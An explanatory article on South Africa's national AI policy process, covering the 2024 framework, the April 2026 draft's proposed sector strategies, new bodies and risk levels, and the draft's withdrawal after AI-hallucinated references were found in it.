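# South Africa's sector-led national AI policy

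## How South Africa makes policy, and its work on AI before 2026

South Africa's national AI policy is an unfinished government statement of aims and intended measures on artificial intelligence. *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the government changed the policy's design in July 2026, so that the government will issue guidelines and individual sectors will write their own AI strategies. The revised text will not be public until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026), so the July change has been reported but not adopted.

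The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT), under its minister, Solly Malatsi, leads the work on AI policy. The department is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting and digital services, but AI is also used in hospitals, banks and classrooms, where other ministers hold the powers and the budgets. A sector here means an area of the economy or of public service with its own department, its own laws and often its own regulator. A sector regulator has legal powers over one such area, typically to license firms, attach conditions to the licences and act against firms that break the rules. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority does this for financial firms, and the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA) does it for telecoms and broadcasting. The Information Regulator enforces the data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act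 of 2013 (POPIA), in every sector.

### From a department to Cabinet

Cabinet adopted a common procedure for making policy only in December 2020. Until then each department had worked to its own standards, and officials routinely confused policies with strategies, frameworks and regulations, according to the Presidency's *National Policy Development Framework 2020* (2020). The DCDT wrote in its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) that it had followed this procedure for AI. It published this document, the April draft, on 10 April 2026 and later withdrew it.

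Officials in a government department start by researching the problem, comparing options and writing a discussion document. They also write a first assessment of who would gain and who would lose from each option, which a unit in the Presidency checks. The officials then write the draft policy and a second, fuller assessment, which goes to the same unit.

The next step is the clusters, which are groups of ministries with related work. The government set them up in 1999/2000 to get departments to plan together. The five ministerial clusters match five Cabinet committees and cover the economy, employment and infrastructure; social protection; governance; justice and security; and international cooperation and trade. Directors-general, the civil servants who head departments, meet in parallel clusters that support the ministers. The DCDT took its draft AI policy through all five clusters.

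Cabinet then decides whether the draft may go out for comment. The Presidency's example flow chart requires only the minister's approval at this point, but the AI policy went to Cabinet. The department publishes the draft in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, with a closing date for comments. Officials then revise the text, update the impact assessment and take the policy back through the clusters to Cabinet, which approves a final version for implementation. The AI policy therefore needs Cabinet's approval twice, first only for consultation and then for implementation.

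The Presidency puts the minimum time for making a policy at roughly 12 to 21 months. Its durations for diagnosis, design and adoption add up to only seven to ten months, so the longer figure appears to include implementation planning, monitoring and evaluation. The AI policy is slow by either count, since almost two years passed between the DCDT's first discussion document and Cabinet's permission to consult on a draft. The Presidency attributes delays of this kind to consultation and the approval structures, as drafting tends to go fairly quickly. It also warns that rushed policies are often deferred, usually because the department consulted badly.

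Section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution gives the President and the Cabinet the power to develop and implement national policy, and Malatsi cited it when he published the April draft. Parliament holds the separate power to make law.

### What a policy can do in law

In South African law, policies, guidelines, regulations and Acts differ in who makes them and whom they bind, but reports about AI governance often don't distinguish between them.

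| Instrument | Who makes it | Procedure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | A bill, public comment, debate and votes, then the President's assent | Binds everyone within its scope |
| Regulation | Usually a minister, using a power that an Act grants | Publication for comment, certification by state law advisers, the minister's approval | Binds, but only within the limits of its parent Act; a court can strike it down |
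| Policy | Cabinet or, in some sectors, a minister | The stages above | Guides departments and regulators; does not by itself bind the public |
| Guideline | A department or regulator | No common procedure | Advice, unless a law, regulation or licence condition gives it force |

The last row matters because the Presidency's 2020 framework explicitly excludes both guidelines and strategies. Unless another law requires these steps, a department can issue either type of document without a gazette notice, a comment period or a Cabinet decision. That makes them quick to write and correct, which is an advantage with a technology that changes every few months. But a plan built on central guidelines and sector strategies could end up with most of its substance in documents that the framework does not require anyone to put out for comment.

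A policy is often a step towards a law. The Presidency holds that no department should draft a bill without a policy document behind it, because bills without one have tended to be weak and open to legal challenge. The national AI policy should therefore come before any government bill for an AI Act, although individual members of Parliament may introduce their own bills.

The leading case on what happens when a policy conflicts with a law arose from a dispute over a casino licence. In November 1998 the gambling board of the Western Cape province selected Pinnacle Point for the licence. The provincial cabinet's policy required the winning bidder to lodge irrevocable bank guarantees within seven days. Pinnacle Point failed to produce a guarantee in that time, or in the months of extensions that the board allowed, and in May 1999 the board recognised its rival, Akani, as the successful applicant.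 Pinnacle Point went to court. Akani argued that the cabinet's policy bound the board, so Pinnacle Point had lost its place as soon as the deadline passed.

The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected that defence and set the board's decision aside. The provincial Act let the board require guarantees as a licence condition and set their terms, and the cabinet could not take that power away by issuing a policy. Harms (2001) wrote in *Akani Garden Route (Pty) Ltd v Pinnacle Point Casino (Pty) Ltd*, "Policy determinations cannot override, amend or be in conflict with laws", and the other four judges agreed. The rule covers conflicts with regulations as well as Acts. Harms added that a government that wants a policy to bind the public should normally put it into a law, regulation or rule.

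A lower court had reached the same result by reasoning that the seven-day rule was too detailed to count as "policy". Harms thought this distinction unhelpful, since a government's course of action may be general or specific. He relied instead on the separation of powers, because little would be left of the legislature's role if the executive could change an Act by announcing a policy. Although the provincial Act made the board's control of gambling subject to the cabinet's policy determinations, the policy could not override the Act's own terms.

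If Cabinet adopted an AI policy requiring banks to explain every automated loan refusal within two days, the policy alone would not give a refused customer an enforceable right to that explanation. If an Act left the question to a financial regulator's judgment, Cabinet could not decide it instead. It would have to persuade the regulator, find a minister with a suitable power to make regulations, or ask Parliament to legislate.

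### The road to a draft

Mlindi Mashologu, the DCDT's deputy director-general for the digital society and economy, told Parliament's communications committee in February 2026 that work on AI policy had begun in the background in 2020 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed*). The public part started on 5 April 2024, when the DCDT launched a discussion document at an AI Government Summit. According to *The AI National Policy*, a bulletin from the law firm Werksmans, the document was meant to open a conversation between government and business that would lead to a national policy. The digital-policy organisation CIPESA reported that the document set out six pillars for ethical AI, including accountability and inclusivity, and proposed a council of experts to help the DCDT write a national AI strategy.

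Reactions to the document were mixed. Lucien Pierce, a technology lawyer quoted by ITWeb, called it disappointing because it was too long, was full of jargon and errors, and had few clear deliverables. He also pointed out that it never mentioned the government's own draft policy on data and cloud computing, on which much use of AI would depend. Lawyers from the firm Bowmans noted in TechCentral's *South Africa takes first steps to crafting AI policy* (2024) that others thought it a good first step.

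Four months later the DCDT replaced it with a shorter, tidier document, the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024). The framework has twelve pillars. Four concern capacity: talent, digital infrastructure, research and innovation, and the use of AI in government. The other eight concern conduct: ethical guidelines, privacy, safety and security, transparency, fairness, human control, professional responsibility, and cultural and human values. The contents page lists only nine pillars, which may be why some commentators give that number. Each pillar has an aim and a few measures, most of them a sentence long.

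In 2024, the DCDT was already planning for sector strategies and gave them as a key reason for having a national policy. The national policy would set overarching positions, from which healthcare, education, finance and other industries would derive strategies suited to their own needs. In the same pages, the DCDT described the future policy as the basis for AI regulations and "potentially an AI Act". It was therefore keeping two options open, one through the sectors and one through a horizontal law, which is a single law covering AI in all sectors, like the European Union's AI Act.

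The DCDT asked for feedback and wanted to finish its formal consultations by the end of September 2024, according to TechCentral's *South Africa publishes national AI policy framework* (2024). It received 32 submissions, which is a small number for a policy meant to cover the whole economy.

The most important criticism came from Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. In *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024) approved of the framework's emphasis on evidence but objected that it assigned no specific responsibilities and had no mechanism for coordinating across sectors. They added that budgets were tight and nobody had explained how the state would pay for new structures. They also wanted closer links to existing policy on trade, competition and development, and more attention to the price of internet access, which keeps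 many South Africans offline even where there is coverage.

The text supports the central complaint. One pillar calls for a code of conduct for AI professionals without saying who would write it, whom it would cover or what would follow from a breach. Another calls for stronger data protection law but names no department to prepare the amendments. The DCDT could fairly reply that this was a first step towards a policy and that assignments would come later. Timcke and colleagues anticipated something like that reply, arguing that it was not too early to start describing institutions, or at least to start debating different models. They seem right, particularly for a policy that relies on sectors. A single AI regulator would have been the obvious body to take on any task nobody else had claimed, but with the work spread over a dozen departments and regulators, an unassigned task may stay undone.

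After the consultation, the draft moved slowly through the clusters. Judging by the timetable in the April draft, the DCDT had hoped to finish in the 2025/26 financial year. But when its officials briefed Parliament on 24 February 2026, five weeks before that year ended, the draft had not yet reached Cabinet. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that it had passed its impact assessment and that all the directors-general clusters had agreed to it. According to TechCentral's *South Africa's draft AI policy headed to cabinet* (2026), the economic cluster's ministers were to discuss it in March, before it went to a Cabinet committee. It would then go to Cabinet, followed by sixty days of public comment and a final policy during 2026/27, with regulations and guidelines complete by 2027/28. Some members of the parliamentary committee asked whether the DCDT could go faster, and Mashologu said it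 would try.

The officials were also clearer by now about who would regulate AI. There would be no single regulator. ICASA would take part, and the DCDT had spoken to the Information Regulator and others about which areas each would cover. Mashologu said the policy would not be a blanket framework and that each sector would use it to write its own strategy. The officials had partly answered the criticism of 2024 by naming at least some of the bodies involved, but they had not yet settled which body would do what. Mzekandaba reported that committee members were still asking for clear accountability mechanisms.

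Cabinet approved the draft for public comment at its meeting of 25 March, which it combined with a special sitting on 1 April. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, announced the decision on 2 April, according to Bowmans' *South Africa* (2026). The draft appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June. Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April, sixteen days into the consultation, because its reference list contained invented sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

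## What the April 2026 draft proposed

The 86-page April draft from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies combined two designs for governing AI. Under one, the government would set national principles and each sector would write its own strategy. Under the other, the government would set up new central bodies, including an AI regulator. The department did not settle how sectors and the central bodies would divide the work, so readers came away with quite different ideas of what it was proposing.

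The draft's stated vision was "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". The DCDT grouped its measures under six pillars and split the pillars into fourteen "strategic building blocks". Twelve of the blocks matched the twelve pillars of the 2024 framework. The other two, on start-ups and international cooperation, were new.

| Pillar | Examples of the proposed measures |
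|---|---|
| Capacity and talent development | AI in the curriculum from the first years of school; national data centres and supercomputers; internet access as a socio-economic right |
| AI for inclusive growth and job creation | Research centres; start-up accelerators; an AI Innovation Fund; regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision |
| Responsible governance | Stronger data protection; a code of conduct for AI professionals; legal remedies against deepfakes |
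| Ethical and inclusive AI | Rules for high-risk systems; bias testing; most of the new central bodies |
| Cultural preservation and international integration | AI tools to preserve indigenous languages, art and music; live translation between the 12 official languages |
| Human-centred deployment | Human oversight of critical decisions; plain-language notices to people whom an AI system affects; AI in public administration |

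The DCDT left much of this vague on purpose. In a note at the front, it called the draft a work in progress and explained that open-ended wording would let industry and specialists help find the right definitions. In some places it had not chosen between opposing positions. The part on infrastructure recommends partnerships with foreign cloud providers, then adds "a contrary view" that relying on them would compromise the security of sensitive South African data. A consultation paper can reasonably set out both views, but these appear in a list of policy interventions, where a company or another department would look to see what the government intended to do.

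### Sector strategies

In the same note, the DCDT argued for sector strategies because AI has so many uses that "a general national policy cannot, and should not, address every aspect of AI". The national policy would identify core principles. Sector working groups would then write roadmaps for putting them into practice, which would form a basis for each sector's strategy and guidelines. The DCDT linked these groups to the Cabinet clusters and gave manufacturing, energy, infrastructure, transport and trade as examples.

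It is unclear which sectors would have had to write a strategy. The DCDT called education, healthcare and agriculture critical for AI, but its examples for the working groups include none of them. Another passage mentions healthcare, education, security and finance, and a third replaces security with agriculture and manufacturing. These lists are only illustrative, so they don't settle which sectors would be included. The DCDT also did not say who would convene the groups, who would sit on them, or whether a minister could decline to take part.

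The draft required each sector's strategy to include timelines, milestones and performance indicators, such as rates of AI adoption and results of bias mitigation. Its conclusion added that every sector must set measurable targets, assign them to responsible institutions and attach a budget. This partly addressed Research ICT Africa's 2024 complaint that nobody had specific responsibilities, but the draft mostly left the sectors to assign them. The DCDT proposed no consequence for a sector that produced no strategy or an unfunded one.

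The DCDT would act as custodian of the policy. It would monitor the strategies of sectors, industries and provinces, and "intervene to find solutions" when sectors disagreed, but it would not have the power to decide the outcome. For example, if the health department wanted a doctor to review every AI diagnosis, while the financial regulators were content for insurers to set premiums using unreviewed ones, the DCDT could bring the two sides together and suggest a compromise. It could not impose one through the policy, because the department and the regulators would be acting under their own Acts, which a policy cannot override.

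The proposed working groups were well received, even by people who disliked the rest of the draft. Stafford Masie, an investor in South African AI start-ups, attacked most of the draft in an open letter on TechCentral but called the working groups "the right architecture". In *Draft national AI policy* (2026), the law firm Webber Wentzel told its clients to expect obligations that were "similar, but not uniform" across sectors. That would suit a bank or a hospital, but a company selling the same system to both would have to meet two sets of rules. The DCDT itself acknowledged that flexible regulation could produce inconsistent standards and reduce public trust.

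### Seven new bodies

Section 4.6 of the draft lists seven entities that the government would establish as a result of the policy.

| Body | What it would do |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or National AI Office | Coordinate the policy's implementation and later revisions, bring together government, industry and civil society, and monitor progress |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical governance on bias, privacy and fairness, with input from companies' own ethics boards |
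| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit AI systems, issue certifications, and assess effects on gender equality and human rights |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | Let people challenge AI-driven decisions and obtain redress |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people and organisations that AI has harmed, where liability is hard to determine |
| National AI Safety Institute | Work with similar bodies abroad on the science of AI safety, and write and update safety guidelines |
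| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Monitor service delivery across government and society, to make it more efficient |

TechCentral called these seven "oversight bodies" in an article that described the draft as a bureaucrat's dream. The label doesn't fit the Monitoring Centre, which would use AI to monitor public services rather than oversee AI. A later passage in the draft proposes a mechanism to combine data from different sources into "a complete security and activity view". Such a government system would need more oversight than most, and the DCDT did not say which of the other six bodies would provide it.

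Most of the seven proposed bodies would also have needed a law before they could do their jobs. The DCDT suggested that the Ethics Board could be a non-profit company, either under government influence or more independent and partly publicly funded. A non-profit company can publish advice or run a voluntary scheme, but it would need an Act to give it the power to order a bank to stop using a credit model. The Regulatory Authority would also need an Act to make audits compulsory, as would the Ombudsperson to order binding redress. The DCDT did not identify an existing or planned Act that would grant these powers.

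Under the draft, several bodies would have overlapping responsibilities. If a bank's AI model unfairly rejected women who applied for loans, the Ethics Board would have an interest because of the bias, and the Regulatory Authority because it would audit for fairness. The draft also gives the South African Human Rights Commission the task of addressing bias in AI. The Information Regulator would be involved because the model uses personal data, and the financial regulators because the lender is a bank. The customer would presumably start with the Ombudsperson. The DCDT did not explain which body would act first or whose finding would prevail. Werksmans' *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026) called the plan a recipe for "overlap, turf disputes, and diluted accountability", and warned that South Africa could end up with impressive-sounding institutions that lack the money, staff and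 political independence to do anything meaningful.

Masie wanted to replace all seven bodies with one National AI Office that would report to the minister and have its own protected budget. The DCDT had already accepted that the Commission might house some of the other bodies, so the two positions are closer than the tone of his letter suggests. A merger would save money and reduce the overlap. But the office would be a poor place for the Ombudsperson, who would have to hear complaints about the government's use of AI while working in an office that answered to a minister.

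The Superfund was the most unusual proposal. The DCDT modelled it on the Road Accident Fund, which compensates victims of road accidents. When an AI system causes harm, the fault may lie with its developer, the company that deployed it, a data supplier or the user, and the victim may be unable to find out which. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* treated the proposal as an admission that AI will cause harm and that somebody has to pay.

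The draft does not identify who that would be. The law firm Michalsons noted that the DCDT had not explained where the fund's money would come from, which harms would qualify or how it would structure contributions. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) presumed that taxpayers would pay and asked on what basis, given the strained public finances. The Road Accident Fund is not an encouraging precedent. It depends mainly on a levy on petrol and diesel, and Nozulela reported in the Cape Argus that the government was reviewing this model as drivers switch to electric vehicles. A fuel levy roughly tracks how much people drive, but there is no equally simple measure of how much AI a company uses or how dangerous that use is. Michalsons suggested a levy on high-risk deployments as one possibility, but that would require an agreed definition of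 high risk.

### Old regulators and a new one

Alongside the seven bodies, the DCDT proposed a National AI Regulatory Forum, which it would coordinate. The forum's seven members would be two financial regulators (the Financial Sector Conduct Authority and the South African Reserve Bank), ICASA, the Competition Commission, the Information Regulator, the trade department and the state-run Council for Scientific and Industrial Research. They would coordinate oversight, standards and ethical guidance, and could share sandboxes and audit facilities. Each regulator would keep its responsibilities: ICASA for AI in digital infrastructure and broadcasting, the Information Regulator for privacy, the Competition Commission for fair digital markets, and the financial regulators for financial technology.

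The draft's instructions for ICASA were by far the most detailed, probably because ICASA regulates the industries that the DCDT knows best. ICASA would help write technical standards, require impact assessments for high-risk systems that its licensees use, and learn to audit algorithms. The forum had no regulator from health, education or agriculture, the three sectors that the draft calls critical. Two of the forum's seven members, the research council and the trade department, are not sector regulators.

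Several accounts of the policy gave the impression that it would rely on existing regulators and create no new one. This goes back to the DCDT's briefing to Parliament in February, which Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) presented as a decision against a single AI regulator. Mawson (2026), in *SA's AI policy moves to comment phase*, repeated the point on 5 April, before the text was public, and so did iAfrica. TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* also contrasted South Africa with countries that were creating new regulators, but it described a version dated October 2024, which included an advisory council and a coordination office that do not appear in the gazetted text.

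The gazetted text does propose a new regulator, but the DCDT named it inconsistently. Section 4.6 describes an AI Regulatory Authority with powers to audit and certify. On the same page, section 4.7 lists an "AI Regulatory Council" among the bodies to be set up and does not mention the Authority. The pillar on ethics then calls for an "independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes applications, a task already assigned to the Authority. These could be three separate institutions, but more likely several people drafted the document and nobody reconciled their different names for the same one.

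The April draft did propose a new regulator, the Authority, which would have worked alongside the existing regulators rather than replacing them. South Africa was therefore not planning a *single* regulator.

The DCDT did not rule out a standalone AI Act and, as in 2024, left room for future AI legislation. It recommended a mixture of horizontal and sector-specific regulation, and listed legislation in individual sectors as an option. Some readers were too confident that there would be no horizontal law. Michalsons, for example, told its clients that South Africa would not pass a standalone AI Act. Webber Wentzel's reading, that a unifying Act was unlikely in the near future, is closer to the text.

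### Risk levels

The DCDT wanted stricter rules for more harmful uses of AI and cited the European Union's AI Act as an inspiration. But Alfred Mmoto, who heads policy development at the department, told MPs in February that the department found the EU's regulations concerning and that South Africa's approach was "the middle of the road", TechCentral reported.

The draft has four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, medium and low), though they appear together only in the timetable. The DCDT promised early regulatory requirements for unacceptable risks but did not say it would ban these uses, although the word "unacceptable" suggests a ban. TechCabal reported bans on some manipulative systems and forms of mass surveillance, but it was again describing the older version.

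Most of the duties would apply to high-risk uses. Organisations would have to test these systems for bias, open them to audits and independent certification, and explain their outputs well enough for people to challenge them. The DCDT also offered compulsory licensing as an option. For medium-risk and low-risk uses, it committed only to working out some requirements later, in proportion to the risk.

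The DCDT gave examples of high-risk uses but did not define the term. The examples include credit scoring, law enforcement, healthcare, and systems that control water, electricity or emergency services. Another example, "consumer decision-making systems", could cover anything from a loan refusal to the prices in an online shop.

The draft does not assign anyone to decide what counts as high-risk. Michalsons read it as leaving the matter to sector authorities in consultation with industry, and Werksmans expected the answer in later regulations and sector strategies. ICASA's instructions support both readings, since ICASA could hardly require assessments of high-risk systems without deciding which systems those were. But the requirements for high-risk uses were due to take effect in the same year the sectors adopted their strategies, so someone at the centre would probably have had to draw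 up a list before the sectors were ready. Werksmans complained that this left organisations in limbo. A hospital buying diagnostic software, for example, could not have worked out from the draft which duties it would face, or whom to ask.

In one passage, the DCDT did not distinguish between risk levels. It wanted every AI system, "particularly in high-risk domains", to undergo a compulsory assessment of its effects on gender equality and human rights. Read literally, this would require a company to get a human rights assessment for its spam filter. The DCDT probably didn't mean this, because elsewhere it promised proportional controls and warned against burdening less risky applications.

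The proposals on human oversight have a similar problem. They begin with "critical" decisions but then require oversight at every stage of development. Thaldar and Pillay, two experts quoted in Business Report (2026), said four parts of the draft needed substantive improvement: this blanket requirement, the Superfund, the ownership of health data, and the legal definition of a medical device, which they wanted to extend to AI software in healthcare. A blanket rule would make AI less useful in places with few specialists, where part of its value is that it can help when no doctor is free to check each result.

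The DCDT also seems to have misunderstood reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it recommended as a form of human oversight. Developers use this method to train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The training can improve the model's behaviour, but it happens before the model goes into use and does not put a person in charge of any particular decision.

### Timetable and money

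The DCDT laid out three years of work by government financial year, which runs from April to March:

- **2025/26:** finish the policy, publish draft requirements for unacceptable risks and begin the national guidelines.
- **2026/27:** publish the guidelines, bring in requirements for high-risk uses, draft those for medium and low risk, adopt sector strategies, and start designing the new institutions and securing funds for them.
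- **2027/28:** carry out whatever remained.

After that, the government would review the policy every three years, or sooner if the technology or the law changed significantly.

The first of these years ended on 31 March 2026, ten days before the draft appeared in the Government Gazette. Few people noticed that it was already over. TechCentral called 2025/26 the current financial year on the day of publication, and Webber Wentzel was still advising clients on how to use "Year 1" on 21 April. Officials had most likely forgotten to update the timetable, since they had given Parliament a later one in February. Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026) used a schedule like the February one, with a final policy by March 2027 and sector strategies from 2027/28, a year later than in the draft.

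The draft scheduled the requirements for high-risk uses for the second year, when the government would only be starting to design and fund the bodies meant to enforce them. At first, existing regulators would have had to enforce the requirements alone, with the staff and expertise they already had. Moving all the dates back by a year would not have fixed this, because the requirements would still have come due before the new bodies were ready.

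The DCDT gave no budget figure for any of the seven bodies. Its funding proposals were tax breaks, subsidies, research grants, computing credits for start-ups, the AI Innovation Fund, and public investment in data centres and networks. Masie, who stands to gain from such incentives, objected that the draft did not specify a single mechanism. It had no schedule of tax credits, for example, and no ratio for matching private investment with public money. Kaveer Beharee, the founder of Ubiquity AI, said that a policy framework without capable and well-resourced enforcement "is not governance – it is theatre" (quoted in Schutters, 2026, *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa’s AI governance landscape?*).

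### Too much control, or too little

Some lawyers welcomed the draft. Adams & Adams' *South Africa’s Draft National AI Policy* described it as an important shift from conceptual discussion towards a structured national framework. Despite its objections, Werksmans thought the draft was creditable and engaged seriously with international thinking on AI governance. Thaldar and Pillay considered the sandboxes and centres of excellence significant advances. Masie liked the plans for African datasets and indigenous languages.

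Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the draft. People who build or finance AI thought it focused too much on governance and offered too little help. DLA Piper thought it would disappoint developers because it treated AI mainly as a technology to govern and offered limited guidance on how the government would support companies building models and infrastructure. Masie, who had watched founders leave for countries that offered cheap computing and investment, argued that South Africa should build its AI industry before governing it, or at least do both at once. He was especially frustrated that the DCDT had given energy a single bullet point when, by his account, the country had spare electricity that foreign data centres badly needed.

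His complaint about the missing incentives is convincing. His argument about the order is weaker, because AI can harm people in South Africa even if nobody builds it there. A bank can refuse loans using a model developed abroad, and waiting for a domestic industry would not help its customers. The DCDT had proposed that foreign providers should meet local standards of accountability.

Privacy lawyers, by contrast, worried that the draft would protect people too little. Section 71 of POPIA gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Werksmans noted that the DCDT had cited this section without explaining how it would work alongside other rights, such as the right to object or to have information corrected. The firm also feared that the draft's standard of "sufficient explainability" would entrench weaker protection than many multinationals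 already provide under British or European law. DLA Piper asked what would count as sufficient, who would be liable when several companies had contributed to a system, and what the penalties would be.

Werksmans also found a contradiction in the data proposals. The DCDT had endorsed data minimisation, the principle that organisations should collect only the personal information they need, while calling for a national effort to build large datasets for AI and for treating non-private data as a public good. The gazetted text is more troubling than that summary because it extends the idea to "local personal data", which it says "must be treated as a public good" on the grounds that such data provides market intelligence. The DCDT did not explain how to reconcile this with POPIA, which it had promised to enforce strictly.

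## Why the draft was withdrawn

Journalists examined the April draft's reference list while lawyers and investors were still studying its proposals. On 24 April (25 April in some accounts), News24 reported in *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) that several of the academic articles on the list did not exist. Malatsi announced on 26 April that he was withdrawing the draft.

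### The invented references

The list has 67 entries. News24's reporters checked them and concluded that at least six were false, but could not establish the exact number. They named five, all supposed journal articles. One was "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa" by Burman and Sewpersadh, attributed to a 2022 issue of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The journal is real, but its managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, told News24 that it had never published the article, or anyone called Burman. Another entry cited the *AI Policy Journal*, and News24 found no evidence that such a journal exists. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three entries himself and also concluded that they were made up.

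DLA Piper said at least 10% of the academic sources were false. Six false entries out of 67 is 9%, but 28 of the 67 are submissions that companies, regulators and others sent to the department about its 2024 framework. Six of the other 39 would be about 15%.

The false entries were also concentrated in the draft's own subject. The list published by the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies contains seven journal articles on the ethics, law or governance of AI in Africa, and five of them are the false ones that News24 named. Most of the other academic entries are general works on AI and machine learning.

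This pattern fits how language models work. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its training text includes many bibliographies, so it can reproduce the format of a reference almost perfectly. If someone asks for a source on AI law in South Africa, the model may produce, in order, a plausible surname, a recent year, a title made of phrases common in the field, and a suitable journal with a volume number that matches the year. Each part is likely given the parts before it, but nothing in this process checks that the article exists.

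When thousands of authors have cited a real paper, a language model's most likely continuation is often the correct reference. On a subject with few well-known papers, the most likely continuation may blend details from several. The resulting reference, known as a hallucination, can contain accurate details even though the cited paper does not exist. One of the false entries gave a real issue of the *Journal of African Law*, but News24 did not find the listed article there.

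Anné Verhoef, who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that this happens because developers program AI applications to always provide an answer. "Always" is slightly too strong, since developers can train a model to output "I don't know" or connect it to a search engine. But neither method is reliable enough to replace looking up the reference.

### From "minor discrepancies" to withdrawal

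The DCDT at first told News24 that it was reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies" and that these did not affect the draft's substance or policy direction. But in a statement that SAnews carried on 26 April, Malatsi said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

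Formally withdrawing the draft took almost seven more weeks. Cabinet had approved the draft for comment, and on 5 June Ntshavheni announced that it had also approved the withdrawal. She said this would allow the policy to be reworked so that it achieved its goals and set national standards on the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Malatsi then withdrew the draft "in its entirety" through a notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The notice took effect that day, two days after the deadline for public comments, so the consultation formally ran its full course even though the minister had abandoned the draft after sixteen days.

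### Why no reviewer noticed

Many people had the chance to notice the false references. The draft had been through an impact assessment, the clusters of directors-general and ministers, and Cabinet. Malatsi told the GovTech conference in September that his office had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). But that feedback did not cover the references. His account of what went wrong gave Whitehead (2026) its title, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

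Malatsi had given MPs a similar explanation in May. ITWeb reported that he said his ministry had not verified each reference, and that nothing at any stage had suggested undeclared use of AI. The drafters had not marked the references as unverified, as drafters sometimes do.

The review stages also had purposes other than checking sources. A director-general reading the draft for its effects on energy or policing had little reason to study the bibliography and could reasonably assume that the authors had checked it. More readers of this kind would probably not have helped.

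Malatsi told the committee that the DCDT had no internal processes for AI "authentication and verification", which left it vulnerable when people did not disclose that they had used AI. The missing safeguard was less technical than this suggests, because one person with a search engine could have looked up the 39 entries that were not submissions in a day or two. A reader could also have noticed that none of the five false entries had a web link or a DOI, the permanent identifier publishers give to articles, although most of the other academic entries had one or the other. Another entry combined a Human Rights Watch publication and an IT-Online article as if they were a single source.

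The same problem emerged at the Department of Home Affairs that week. *Schreiber suspends home affairs officials over fake AI references* (McLeod, 2026) reports that the department suspended two senior officials after AI-fabricated references were found in its revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection, which Cabinet had also approved. News24 had found more than 100 of them, iAfrica reported. The weakness was evidently not confined to the DCDT, as Cabinet was relying on departments to check their own sources.

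### Who used AI, and who answered for it

At the end of April the DCDT placed two officials on precautionary suspension. It said "irresponsible use of AI tools" had compromised the document, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026). The department has not named them.

Malatsi and the DCDT's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, gave the fullest official account on 26 May, before Parliament's communications committee. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, Jordan-Dyani said the two officials had acknowledged that ChatGPT played a part in editing the draft, which nobody had disclosed at the time. She traced the references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background material. The committee's chairperson, Khusela Sangoni,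 asked whether the false references in South Africa's policy came from that document, but Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way.

The Chilean explanation does not fit the references well. Four of the five titles that News24 listed mention South Africa and the fifth mentions Africa, so a Chilean document would have had little reason to cite them. An AI tool may have adapted Chilean references to South Africa during translation or editing, which would reconcile the two accounts, but this is speculation.

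It is unclear how much of the draft's text came from AI. DLA Piper thought the false references suggested that AI tools had generated the policy itself. The officials reportedly admitted only to using AI for editing. According to iAfrica, Malatsi went somewhat further and spoke of undisclosed AI use "in the formulation of the policy". A chatbot can add or alter references while editing, so the officials' account is at least consistent with what News24 found.

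The hearing was also party-political. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance, which shares power with the African National Congress (ANC). The ANC's study group on communications had issued a statement demanding that he explain how the department came to publish the draft and name the officials responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The group's whip, Shaik Subrathie, called the failure "catastrophic". iAfrica pointed out that the statement did not acknowledge that President Cyril Ramaphosa and the ANC's own ministers had also approved the draft.

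MPs thought the DCDT's presentation was too brief and dealt mostly with remedies instead of what had happened, ITWeb reported. Adil Nchabeleng of the uMkhonto weSizwe party saw nothing wrong in principle with using AI, but wanted to know what guidelines the department had for it. Subrathie asked whether people had overseen any AI the drafters used. Other questions concerned the expert panel Malatsi had appointed to advise on the redraft.

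Several MPs worried that the two suspended officials would become scapegoats for the department's lack of oversight. Jordan-Dyani denied that this was the intention. Malatsi accepted that the department had a "systems challenge" and a "people challenge", and that part of the oversight had been his own.

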